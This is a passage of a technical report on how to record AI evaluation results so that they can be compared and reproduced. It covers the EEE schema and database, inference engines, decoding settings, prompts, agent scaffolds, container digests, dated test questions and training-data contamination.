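The database can hold both conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B, each with the name of its harness. The maintainers do not decide which of two valid results is correct. If a developer objects to a result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit another. Batzner and colleagues had not needed to settle a dispute when they wrote the paper, so nobody knows how well this process would work between competing companies.

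### The database and its users

On May 4, 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 source formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of results at about 230,000.

The count of models is too high, because the database sometimes lists the same model under two names. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are both among the 25 most frequent entries, with about 600 results each, and "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" are also listed separately. Someone who searches for one spelling could miss half of a model's results. The database also counts "Human" as a model. The count of benchmarks needs care too, because many of them are variations on popular ones, according to IBM Research.

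About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and only about 2% came from Stanford CRFM. The database therefore contains mostly scores that others had already published rather than detailed logs.

Other projects have begun to connect to EEE. Hugging Face lets people attach scores to a model's page with a short YAML file that requires only the dataset, the task and the value. According to the EvalEval Coalition, the file can also link to the full EEE record. The coalition's sample file describes the prompt only in a free-text note, "8-shot CoT", which means eight solved examples with written-out reasoning, so readers need the link to find the details. Developers at Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, have also proposed using the EEE schema for their own AI evaluation results. These early signs of adoption don't show that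 the leading AI companies will submit complete records.

### Whether to accept partial records

EEE accepts a record even if most of its optional fields are empty. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a strict standard would shut out most existing results. They measured how often each field had an entry in each of the 31 formats, then averaged the percentages so that every format counted equally:

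| Field | Average share of results with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |

If EEE required every record to state the temperature, it would have to reject an average of 77% of the results from each format. If it required a named hosting platform, only about 2,400 of the 230,000 results would remain. Some of the rest may come from models that evaluators ran on their own machines, but most lack the information. Many of these results are old, and nobody can now find out which settings the evaluator used.

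The disadvantage is that a valid record can contain almost no information about the test. Someone could turn Developer X's announcement in the invented example into an EEE record as follows, leaving out the identifier, the creation time and some smaller entries:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "source_metadata": {"source_type": "documentation", "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"},
  "eval_library": {"name": "unknown", "version": "unknown"},
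  "model_info": {"id": "developer-x/model-x"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "dated-question-set",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.74}
  }]
}
```

The file for the independent laboratory's score for model Y would be nearly identical. A program could read both files, but the customer would know no more than before about why the scores differ. The files might even make the comparison look more reliable than it is, because both passed validation.

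Some of EEE's reviewers want stricter rules. One proposes that every record should include whether the evaluator used a hosted model or a local copy, and a link to the model's weights if they are public. Another suggests a required field for how the data entered the system. The review had 79 open comments and none resolved, so neither request is settled policy.

Requiring a field does not guarantee a useful entry, though. The harness is already required, but the coalition suggests that contributors who don't know it enter "unknown" for both name and version, as in the record above. About 42,000 results also list the hosting platform, an optional field, as unknown. The coalition had not decided whether to accept "unknown" in every field, including those that normally hold a number.

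Old and new results should probably follow different rules. A person who copies a score from a 2023 paper can't supply settings that the paper omits, and rejecting the record would only hide the score. An evaluator who has just run a test usually has the settings in a log, so recording them takes little effort. EEE already distinguishes the two cases by setting `source_type` to `documentation` for a copied score and `evaluation_run` for a new run. The validator could require decoding settings and a harness version only for new runs, and allow an explicit exception where a company hides a setting from its customers.

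Until EEE has such a rule, organisations can set their own. A buyer could ask suppliers for EEE records that include `generation_config` and the item-level file, both of which are optional in the schema. Readers of the public database have to check for gaps themselves or use Evaluation Cards, which show undisclosed fields alongside disclosed ones, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*.

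### EvalCards and Eval Factsheets

Some reporting formats, such as EvalCards (a separate proposal from Evaluation Cards), are mainly for people to read. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers about problems with evaluation reports and concludes that reports should help readers repeat an evaluation, understand it and hold someone responsible for its claims.

An EvalCard summarises many evaluations of one model in a short set of tables. It lists the input types, output types and languages tested, the scores on capability and safety benchmarks, and any risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues want the cards to be easy to write, read and find, and suggest putting `evalcard.md` in the main folder of a model's code repository. They also want developers to provide a way to challenge the claims and to name the team that will respond. Neither EEE nor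 the MRD has a comparable procedure for contacting the developer.

A reader can spot gaps in a short summary in seconds, which would be much harder with a folder of JSON files. For example, the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, lists 11 capability scores, six of them with the metric "N.A", and has an empty safety section. But the card's tables have no columns for the harness or the decoding settings, which would have to go in a footnote or a linked document.

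Eval Factsheets, another 2025 proposal, is a general framework for documenting evaluations. Batzner and colleagues place it among proposals for what to report that do not cover the low-level details of individual runs. An evaluator can use such a document to explain what a test is for and who might use the result, and could publish it alongside an EEE record, preferably with the scores copied automatically so that the two agree.

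### Using EEE and the MRD together

For an evaluation where dates matter, such as the invented one with 500 dated questions, the most practical choice is an EEE record with an item-level file, plus the date and overlap sections of the MRD. Each question's date can go in the `metadata` field of its line in the item-level file. The MRD sections can go in a separate YAML file, linked from one of EEE's `additional_details` fields.

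Some facts, including the model version and the decoding settings, have fields in both formats. The evaluator should generate both files from the same log, or leave these facts out of the MRD file, because two handwritten copies can easily differ. The evaluator may also not know everything the MRD requires. Developer X can look up when its own training data ended, but the laboratory that tested model Y probably can't, and should list the training dates as undisclosed instead of guessing.

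The table below compares the formats. "No" means a format has no dedicated field for the information, although a writer could often put it in a note.

| Information | MRD template | EEE 0.2.2 | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and score | No | Required | Yes |
| Who ran the evaluation | No | Yes | For outside risk assessments |
| Model | Name and checkpoint | Identifier | Name |
| Hosting platform or local software | No | Optional | No |
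| Harness | Script versions | Required, but can be "unknown" | No |
| Decoding settings | Yes | Optional | No |
| Prompts | No | Optional, in the item-level file | Prompting method |
| Item-level results | No | Optional, in a linked file | No |
| Training dates | Yes | No | No |
| Dates of the test data | Yes | No | No |
| Overlap with training data | Yes | No | No |
| Retrieval settings | Yes | No | No |
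| Hardware and cost | Yes | Optional token counts and timing for each item | No |
| Undisclosed information | List with a reason | Blank or "unknown" | "N.A" |

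## Recording the model, the prompts and the software

An evaluator can log nearly all of a test's settings while it runs, but may be unable to recover them later. The table gives a vague entry and a usable entry for each setting common to all tests. The values are only examples.

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | `gpt-4o` | `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, or the repository name and commit hash of an open model |
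| Run date | "2024" | Start and end times of the run |
| Serving software | "Run locally" | vLLM 0.11.0 with 16-bit weights on one H100 GPU |
| Prompt | "Zero-shot" | The template and the finished text for each item |
| Solved examples | "5-shot" | The identifiers of the five examples, in order |
| Decoding settings | "Greedy" | Temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0, one output per item, and every other value in force |
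| Reasoning budget | "Thinking on" | The mode, its token limit and the reasoning tokens used |
| Output limit | "Default" | 1,024 tokens, with 0.2% of outputs cut off |
| Seed | "Fixed" | 42 for sampling, 1234 for picking examples |
| Harness | "lm-eval" | Version, commit hash and a list of exact package versions |

### The model and the date of the run

Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) warn in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that two papers reporting results for `gpt-4o` several months apart may therefore have tested different models. Some providers offer dated versions that avoid this problem. Where they don't, the run date is the best clue to which model was tested, because readers can check it against the provider's list of changes, if there is one. In EEE, the date goes in `evaluation_timestamp`,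 which evaluators should fill in even though it is optional.

For an open model, the equivalent of a dated version is the commit hash of the repository that holds its files. Software given only the repository's name usually loads the `main` branch, which changes whenever the developer uploads new files. Verma (2026) recommends in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that software reject any record that gives `main` as the model's revision.

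Many people run open models in quantised form, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. There are several ways to quantise a model, so "4-bit" does not identify the files. Verma compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The 4-bit version solved five fewer of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test, but did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The 4-bit version of a Mistral model scored higher than the 16-bit version on both tests. Differences this small could be chance, and checking that requires the same files, but Verma's notes do not include the revision of the 4-bit Qwen model.

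### The hosting service or inference engine

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and uses them to generate text. Evaluators often treat engines as interchangeable. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested whether they are by running five open models on five engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. They used the same GPU, prompts and 16-bit precision throughout and set the temperature to zero.

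The largest gap was on GSM8K, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer. Of the four other engines, three came within 0.3 points of the transformers score, and LMDeploy scored 73.5%.

Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of its low score. It added a start-of-text token to each prompt, although Pape and colleagues had set it to use the prompts unchanged. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words, which handicaps a model that writes out long calculations. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains overlap, since their sum exceeds Ollama's shortfall. A record that said "Ollama, temperature 0" would have been accurate but would have omitted both defaults.

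Default settings can change a model's results even when the underlying software is the same. For *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues ran three small models, of about a billion parameters each, through two Hugging Face interfaces that shared the same loaded copy of each model. With random sampling switched off, none of 33 comparisons showed a significant difference. With sampling on and matching settings, two did. When each interface used its own defaults, 19 did. Evaluators should therefore record every setting in use, including defaults they left unchanged.

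The models that Pape and colleagues tested kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, because most of their scores were far apart. In the exception, Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond with transformers but trailed it by half a point, or one question, with LMDeploy. The choice of engine therefore matters most when two models have similar scores.

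What an evaluator can record depends on who runs the model. Pape and colleagues recommend the following:

| How the evaluator runs the model | What to record |
|---|---|
| On their own hardware | Engine and version, exact model files, precision, hardware, decoding settings, prompt template, optimisation settings |
| Through a company's service | Provider, exact model identifier, date, all request settings, any revision or system fingerprint that the service returns |
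| Through a router that passes requests to several companies | Router and version, routing rules, the provider and model that handled each request, whether failed requests went elsewhere |

EEE records a hosting service in `inference_platform` and a local engine's name and version in `inference_engine`. In the invented example, Developer X can fill in the whole first row for model X. If the independent laboratory reached model Y through a company's service, it can record only what that company reveals. Pape and colleagues advise treating results from such services as specific to their date and repeating important tests.

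### Hardware and numerical precision

The same prompt often produces different answers even with the temperature at zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many requests the engine processes together (the batch size). When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

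*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, accuracy varied by up to 9% and output length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Those figures are for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. 32-bit numbers made the results much more consistent but take up twice the memory.

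Different text does not always mean a different score. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 256 questions from GSM8K, changing only the engine component that computes attention (how the model relates tokens to one another). The text changed for 55% of the answers, compared with about 1% when Verma reran the test unchanged. The scores were 90.2% and 92.6%, a difference of six questions, which is too small to show that either component is better. Verma also tested prefix caching, in which the engine reuses its calculations for opening text that several prompts share. Switching it on changed between 34% and 47% of answers on average, depending on the model, but changed average accuracy by less than one point.

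To compare scores, evaluators usually need only record the GPU model and count, the number format and the engine version, and repeat the test. Reproducing the generated text exactly would also require the order of the requests, the batches and the contents of the cache. Few evaluators need to keep all that unless they are investigating a fault.

### The prompt and the solved examples

Software inserts the evaluator's question into a chat template before a chat model receives it. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends and may add a system prompt with general instructions. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt had no solved examples, so a usable record needs the template and the finished text for each item, which can go in EEE's item-level file.

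Even the finished text would not have shown the token that Ollama added, because Ollama added it after receiving the prompt. An evaluator can catch such changes by comparing the engine's reported prompt token count with the expected count. A hosted service may apply a template that outsiders cannot see, so the evaluator can record only the messages sent.

Some developers want to keep their system prompts secret. The format that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose accepts a hash instead of the text. Readers can tell from the hashes whether two runs used the same system prompt, but not how much two prompts differ.

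The label "5-shot" doesn't specify which five examples the evaluator used or their order. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Its score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, with the lowest score coming from the dataset's original order. This result comes from one model and one set of examples, so the effect will often be smaller, but it is large enough that a record should list the examples in order.

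A seed identifies the few-shot examples less reliably than a list of their identifiers. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a toolkit for testing models during development, can store a three-example version of a test as `num_fewshot=3` and `fewshot_seed=1234`. These settings reproduce the selection only if the dataset and the sampling code stay the same. Listing the identifiers as well takes one more line.

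### Decoding settings and output length

"Greedy decoding" means the model always picks the most probable token. The term does not cover repetition penalties, the markers that end an output, the length limit or the number of outputs per item, so the record needs these too. A badly chosen end marker can wipe out every answer, as happened with Pythia-6.9B on one HELM test. If the evaluator samples tokens at random, the record also needs the temperature and any limits on which tokens the model may choose (top-p and top-k).

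The output limit can have a larger effect than any other setting. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and changed only the maximum number of tokens it could write:

| Output limit (tokens) | Outputs cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In a separate run, raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed only seven answers and did not improve the score. A reader who sees "256 tokens" in a record can't tell whether that was enough, since it is ample for a multiple-choice letter but too short for a worked solution. The share of outputs that reached the limit shows whether it was enough, and this can be counted with most engines because they report why each output ended.

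Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a higher token limit. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them on reasoning, never reached a final answer and scored 8.4%. The record should give the reasoning mode, any separate limit on reasoning, and the number of tokens used for reasoning and for the answer. A prompt asking for short reasoning does not count as a limit, because the model may still reason at length. If a service offers only reasoning levels such as "high", the evaluator should record the level and the number of tokens used.

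In EEE, the settings for Verma's 1,024-token run would look like this, with other required fields left out:

```json
{
  "model_info": {
    "id": "Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
    "inference_engine": {"name": "vllm", "version": "0.11.0"}
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GSM8K",
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 1024},
      "additional_details": {"reasoning_mode": "off", "share_cut_off": "0.002"}
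    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.9318}
  }]
}
```

The two names under `additional_details` are made up for this example.

### Seeds and repeated runs

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed makes the generator produce the same sequence. It can control how tokens are sampled, which solved examples are chosen and which test items are selected. These steps may have separate seeds, so "seed 42" is ambiguous unless the step it applied to is also recorded. Some hosted services do not let users set a seed, and evaluators should record when this is the case.

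A seed does not control rounding. Pape and colleagues repeated each test with 12 seeds at temperature zero, and most scores did not change. However, one Qwen model's GPQA Diamond score varied on the vLLM engine, with a reported spread of ±2.6 points. Evaluators should therefore report the number of runs and the score of each one. Repeating a test on a single engine won't reveal an error that the engine makes every time, such as adding a token to every prompt.

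### The harness and its packages

The record should include the harness's version number, any local changes to its code and, if the evaluator installed it from a repository, the commit hash. But the harness relies on other packages, which can change the test even when the harness stays the same. In the HELM rerun by Batzner and colleagues, the sample changed because of the pandas library. Version 2.0.3 reproduced the published sample, while 2.3.3 produced the new one, so the name and version of the harness would not have been enough to find the cause.

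Package managers can export a list of every installed package with its exact version, which the evaluator can attach to the record. An entry such as "pandas 2.x" would not have distinguished the two versions. Verma's sample record has the same weakness, since it lists PyTorch, the library that does most of the calculations, as version "2.x". However, Verma presents the values only as illustrations.

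### The scaffold, tools and stopping rule of an agent

When a model acts as an agent, the scaffold can affect the result as much as the model does. Batzner and colleagues list scores and total costs from HAL, an agent leaderboard, for two Anthropic models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computational results of published research. The two scaffolds are Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and CORE-Agent, which was built for the benchmark.

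| Model | Claude Code | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% ($87) | 42.2% ($169) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% ($332) | 51.1% ($412) |

Opus 4.5 leads by 35.6 points in Claude Code and trails by 8.9 points in CORE-Agent. The percentages fit a test with 45 tasks, so the 8.9-point gap is only four tasks and could be chance. The 35.6-point gap is 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A record that named only the model could correctly report either 77.8% or 42.2% for Opus 4.5.

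A record should also identify the scaffold by commit hash, as well as by name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. One evaluator had used the benchmark's official agent code and the other a custom scaffold. The maintainers had since moved the official code's version label, so without a commit hash it was hard to tell which version the first evaluator had used.

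The record also needs the system prompt and the list of tools, because the same scaffold can run with or without web search. In olmo-eval, a user can run a set of questions without tools, then add one option to the command to run it again with a search agent. The questions and scoring stay the same, so the benchmark's name would not distinguish the two scores. Ai2 keeps the test's definition separate from the settings for running it, and evaluators who use other software can organise their records the same way.

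A stopping rule limits an agent's steps, tokens or time, and has much the same effect as an output limit. An agent that runs out of steps fails the task, even if it was about to finish. The evaluator should record each limit and the number of attempts that reached it, and write "until completion" only if there was no limit. If the agent attempts each task several times, the evaluator should also explain how those attempts were combined into a score, since the average of five attempts and the best of five are very different measures.

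### Why to record a container digest

Agents usually work inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The evaluator starts the container from an image, a stored copy of those files. If the image has a different compiler version or lacks a library, the agent may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

People usually refer to a container image by its name and a tag, as in `osworld-env:latest`. A tag is a label that the publisher can move to a different image at any time, so someone who downloads `osworld-env:latest` a year after the original test may get different software. A tag that looks like a version number, such as `1.0`, is less likely to move, but the publisher can usually move that too.

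A digest is a hash that container software computes from an image's contents, and it begins with `sha256:`. Changing any file in the image changes the digest, so a given digest always refers to the same image, and the software can check a download against it. The evaluator can look up the digest when the test runs and copy it into the record.

Build instructions can't replace an image's digest. The documentation for MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, gives a command for building the image, but two people who run it at different times can end up with different images. A digest can't restore an image that the publisher has deleted, so the evaluator should also keep a copy of the image. The digest also doesn't cover websites or other outside services that the agent uses during the test.

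### The cost of a run

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask evaluators to record input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, running time and the cost in dollars at a stated price. Prices change, so a dollar figure alone soon becomes hard to interpret, but readers can recalculate the cost from the token counts.

Systems with the same score can differ in cost and speed. Batzner and colleagues report that the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw both scored 45.1% with GPT-5.4 on CocoaBench, another agent test. Codex cost about $0.70 per task and took 378 seconds on average, while OpenClaw cost about $1.00 and took 502 seconds. An unexpectedly high cost can also suggest that the evaluator made many attempts at each task and reported the best one.

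### How much published papers disclose

Two audits have checked how many of these details researchers publish. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined the papers that introduced 12 benchmarks, eight for agents and four static ones such as MMLU, along with their public code repositories. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories:

| Category | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
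|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and decoding settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave a container digest, and none reported the cost of running the models in a form that met the audit's rules. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

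The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is less reliable than it looks because one auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and several scores were close calls. The cost scores also seem inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a static coding test, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got zero although it also reported training time. The scaffold category, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average, contrary to what Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. Without that category, the average would be 0.36. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, and later papers that use them may disclose more about their scaffolds.

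*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 about systems that combine a model with document search, tools or a chain of prompts. Two people independently checked each paper for eight kinds of information, with substantial agreement. Randomness controls (seeds, sampling methods and the number of runs) were missing in 75% of the papers. Intermediate traces, such as the documents a system retrieved or the tools it called, were missing in 61%. Without traces, a reader can see that a system gave a wrong answer but can't tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

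They also tried to reconstruct the set-ups of 20 of the papers from the text and appendices alone, and report that they succeeded with two. Missing randomness controls were an obstacle in 80% of cases, and missing prompts and missing decoding settings were each an obstacle in 60%. Two successes are hard to reconcile with their results table, in which none of the 20 papers fully specifies its prompts or decoding settings, although success required both. A reader might have found some of the missing details in code repositories.

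Pattnayak and Bhatia propose a ten-field card, also called ReproEvalCard, to fill these gaps. It covers the prompts, the model and its decoding settings, the tools, the traces, the randomness controls, document retrieval and any model that grades the answers. It has no separate fields for the inference engine, the run date or the cost, so it works better as a checklist for complex systems than as a replacement for an EEE record.

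Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers, and concluded that the evaluation software should write the record automatically. They published additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent programs save their settings to a file at the end of every run. Verma recommends creating the record before the model starts and adding the results afterwards, so a run that crashes still leaves a record of its settings.

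## Recording the test data and its dates

A complete log of settings is of limited use if readers can't tell which questions the model answered, and the benchmark's name often isn't enough to identify them. LiveBench, for example, is a general test built partly from recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, LiveBench's maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions every month. They replace the full set in roughly six months, so scores from a year apart may be based on entirely different questions. The test also grew from six categories to seven, which changes what the average measures.

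### Identifying the questions

A record should let someone else assemble exactly the same set of questions. The entries below are only examples.

| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and version | "LiveCodeBench" | Release v6 and the commit hash of the dataset's repository |
| Split | "Held-out data" | `test` |
| Subset | "Recent problems" | Problems released from January 1 to April 30, 2025, and how many there are |
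| Exclusions | "Broken items removed" | The rule, and the identifiers of the items it removed |
| Items | Row numbers | The identifier and content hash of every item |

A dataset's creators divide it into parts called splits, usually for training, development and testing. Two evaluators who use different splits test models on different questions, even if both report the dataset's name and version correctly.

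Evaluators often run only some of the items in a split. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes one such subset well and another poorly. For NaturalCodeBench, a coding test, the researchers ran each problem's official solution against the problem's test cases and dropped the 12 problems whose solutions failed. They listed the identifiers of those 12 and used the remaining 58, so anyone can rebuild the set. For LiveCodeBench, another coding test, the paper gives the release but describes the subset only as problems from "a recent time window". If an evaluator picks items at random, the record needs the resulting list as well as the seed.

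Row numbers can't replace content hashes, because they point to different questions if the order of the file changes, as in the HELM rerun by Batzner and colleagues.

Even an extra space in the text changes a content hash, so the record has to specify which text was hashed, including whether it contained the answer options and in what order. The record also has to include the hash function, such as SHA-256.

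In EEE's HELM converter, the hash depends on the wording of the prompt. The converter for EleutherAI's harness also keeps separate hashes for the dataset entry, the prompt and the answer. The hash of the dataset entry is the best for matching questions across evaluators, and the hash of the prompt shows whether the wording was also the same. An evaluator who can't publish the questions can still publish hashes of them, and another laboratory with the same dataset can check that its questions match.

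### Which dates to record

At least six dates can matter, and a single field called "date" could hold any of them. The MRD template and version 0.2.2 of EEE cover different ones:

| Date | What a reader can work out from it | MRD template | EEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the training data | Which questions the model could have seen | `train.window` | No field |
| Date of each question | Which questions belong in a time slice | Only the range for the whole test, in `test.window` | No field, but it fits in the item's `metadata` |
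| Snapshot of the test set | Which version of the questions the evaluator used | `test.snapshot_date` | No field |
| Snapshot of the search index | What the model could look up | `index_or_session_store.snapshot_date` | No field |
| Date of the run | Which version of a hosted model answered | No field | `evaluation_timestamp` |
| Creation of the record | How old the file is | No field | `retrieved_timestamp` |

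The two formats have no dedicated date fields in common. EEE has three timestamps because `evaluation_timestamp` can appear for both the whole run and a single result, in case the evaluator ran tests on different days.

A sample entry in the MRD checklist, from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, shows why each date needs to be recorded separately. The training data ends in March 2024, the search index dates from May 1, 2025, and the test questions come from June 2025. Neither the training data nor the index could therefore contain anything published in June 2025. A newer index might, even if the model and the questions stayed the same.

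EEE's run date can be wrong when it comes from a converter. The HELM converter uses the time of the earliest request in the log, but if it finds none, it enters the time of conversion. A run from 2023 could then appear to date from 2026. If the run date and the creation date are identical, the reader should check the original log.

A question can also have several dates of its own. Someone may have written it in May, published it in June and based it on an event from 2019. To judge whether a model could have seen the question in training, a reader needs the date when it first became public. The record should state what kind of date it gives, for example in EEE's item-level file:

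```json
{
  "sample_id": "q0312",
  "metadata": {"item_date": "2025-04-17", "date_basis": "first published online"}
}
```

The two names under `metadata` and all the values are made up, and the line omits other required fields. If an evaluator gives only the date range for the whole test, as in the MRD template, readers cannot pick out the later questions themselves.

### The common time slice

A model may have seen any question that was public before its training cutoff, so a model with a later cutoff could have seen more of the test. Evaluators usually address this by comparing two models only on questions dated after the later of their cutoffs.

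In the invented example, suppose model X's cutoff is March 2025 and model Y's is December 2024. The later cutoff, March 2025, doesn't specify a day, so it is safest to assume the last day of the month and begin the common slice on April 1, 2025. Of the 500 questions, 200 are from before that date and 300 are from after it.

| Questions | Model X | Model Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 1, 2025 (200) | 170 (85.0%) | 145 (72.5%) | +12.5 points |
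| After that (300) | 200 (66.7%) | 205 (68.3%) | −1.7 points |
| All (500) | 370 (74.0%) | 350 (70.0%) | +4.0 points |

X goes from leading by four points to trailing by 1.7 points. Its lead comes entirely from the 200 older questions, all of which could have been in its training data. Y's training data could have included the ones published by December 2024, but not those from the following three months.

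The test no longer gives the customer a good reason to prefer X, but it doesn't establish that Y is better either. X trails Y by five questions out of 300, or about 1.7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points if the two models' answers are independent.

Nobody could do this calculation from the two announcements alone. It requires both cutoffs, a date for every question, and item-level results for both models on the same questions. Testing each model on everything after its own cutoff would give Y three months of questions that X didn't get.

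The rule works for any number of models if the evaluator uses the latest cutoff among them. Each new model with a later cutoff shrinks the slice, so leaderboard maintainers who follow the rule have to recalculate the older models' scores or keep collecting questions.

### Benchmarks with dated questions

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three competitive programming sites and records each one's release date. The paper introducing it, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), plots models' scores by month. DeepSeek-Instruct did considerably worse on LeetCode problems released from September 2023, when the model came out, and GPT-4o did considerably worse on those released from November 2023, its training cutoff. The team therefore compared the models only on later problems.

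Problem dates stop helping once a model's training cutoff is later than the last problem. Release v6 has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, so if either model's training data extends beyond April 2025, no problems are new to both models by date. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, still uses the benchmark to test models released after its last problems, and acknowledges that contamination may have affected the results. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the 1,055 problems as a positive control, a case of documented contamination that a detection method should find. "LiveCodeBench v6" in a record is therefore no evidence that the problems were new to the model, so the record also has to give the time window.

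Newer benchmarks report falls in scores too, but the causes are harder to establish. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tests 38 models on medical cases and finds that 32 scored lower on cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set. The largest fall was 3.99%, for Kimi-K2. Because the full set includes the later cases, these models' falls from older to newer cases must be larger than reported. Contamination could explain the falls, but so could changes in medicine. A model with outdated knowledge can fail a new case even if none of the old ones were in its training data.

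*LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test built from school exam papers, tries to isolate the effect of time by comparing its main set, from March 2026, with 358 questions from papers released around June 2025. The researchers sampled the older questions to match the main set's proportions by subject and format. They found a consistent gap between the two sets, largest for the smallest open model, and consider this compatible with memorisation. They describe the sets as differing only in release date. This is a strong assumption, because exams from different months can differ in difficulty even when the mix of subjects is the same.

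Not every test shows a sudden fall in scores. *InteractBench* (2026), a competitive programming benchmark, reports the average scores of six model configurations on problems from a given year onwards, with the starting year moved progressively forward. The averages changed gradually. This is evidence against a large block of memorised problems from one period, but contamination spread over many years could produce the same gradual change.

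*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proves that a gap between scores on older and newer questions can arise without any leakage, so a fall in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination. A researcher first needs a separate model of how scores change with recency. The paper also cites evidence that scores on questions written or reworded by language models do not decline over time, even when the models have been exposed to the material, so the absence of a decline doesn't rule out contamination.

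Evaluators who use the common slice don't need to know why scores are higher on the older questions, because they leave those questions out for every model. They need an explanation only if they want to claim that a particular model had memorised the test.

### Cutoffs and search in forecasting tests

A model that can search the web during a test may find the answer online, even if the answer was published after the model's training cutoff. This matters most in forecasting tests, where a model predicts the outcome of an event. Questions about future events are safe from leakage, but evaluators can normally use them only once. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse them after the outcome is known.

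Their test has 300 questions with fixed answer options, about events with recorded resolution dates from March 12 to September 21, 2026. For each question, the search cutoff is the day before the resolution date. The system then applies three controls:

1. It admits a question for a model only if the model's training cutoff is no later than the search cutoff.
2. It restricts the search tool to pages dated no later than the search cutoff. The model chooses the search terms but can't change the date.
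3. A second model reads each search result and removes it if it mentions anything later than the search cutoff. This filter doesn't see the question or the answer, so it can't remove a page merely for supporting the right option.

Ma and colleagues tested 15 models in 27 configurations, with three attempts at each question. The latest training cutoff they recorded was March 10, 2026, and the earliest search cutoff was March 11. All 300 questions therefore qualified for all 27 configurations, so every configuration can be scored on the same full set.

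In a separate experiment, four models answered the same questions without search, with search restricted by date, and with both the date restriction and the filter. GLM-5 scored 45.45 out of 100 without search, 72.45 with the date restriction alone and 56.10 with the filter added. Across the four models, leaving out the filter raised the score by 12.65 to 16.35 points. In the main test, the best and worst of the 27 configurations were 11 points apart. A record that mentions a date restriction but not whether there was a filter could therefore omit something that affects the score more than the choice of model does.

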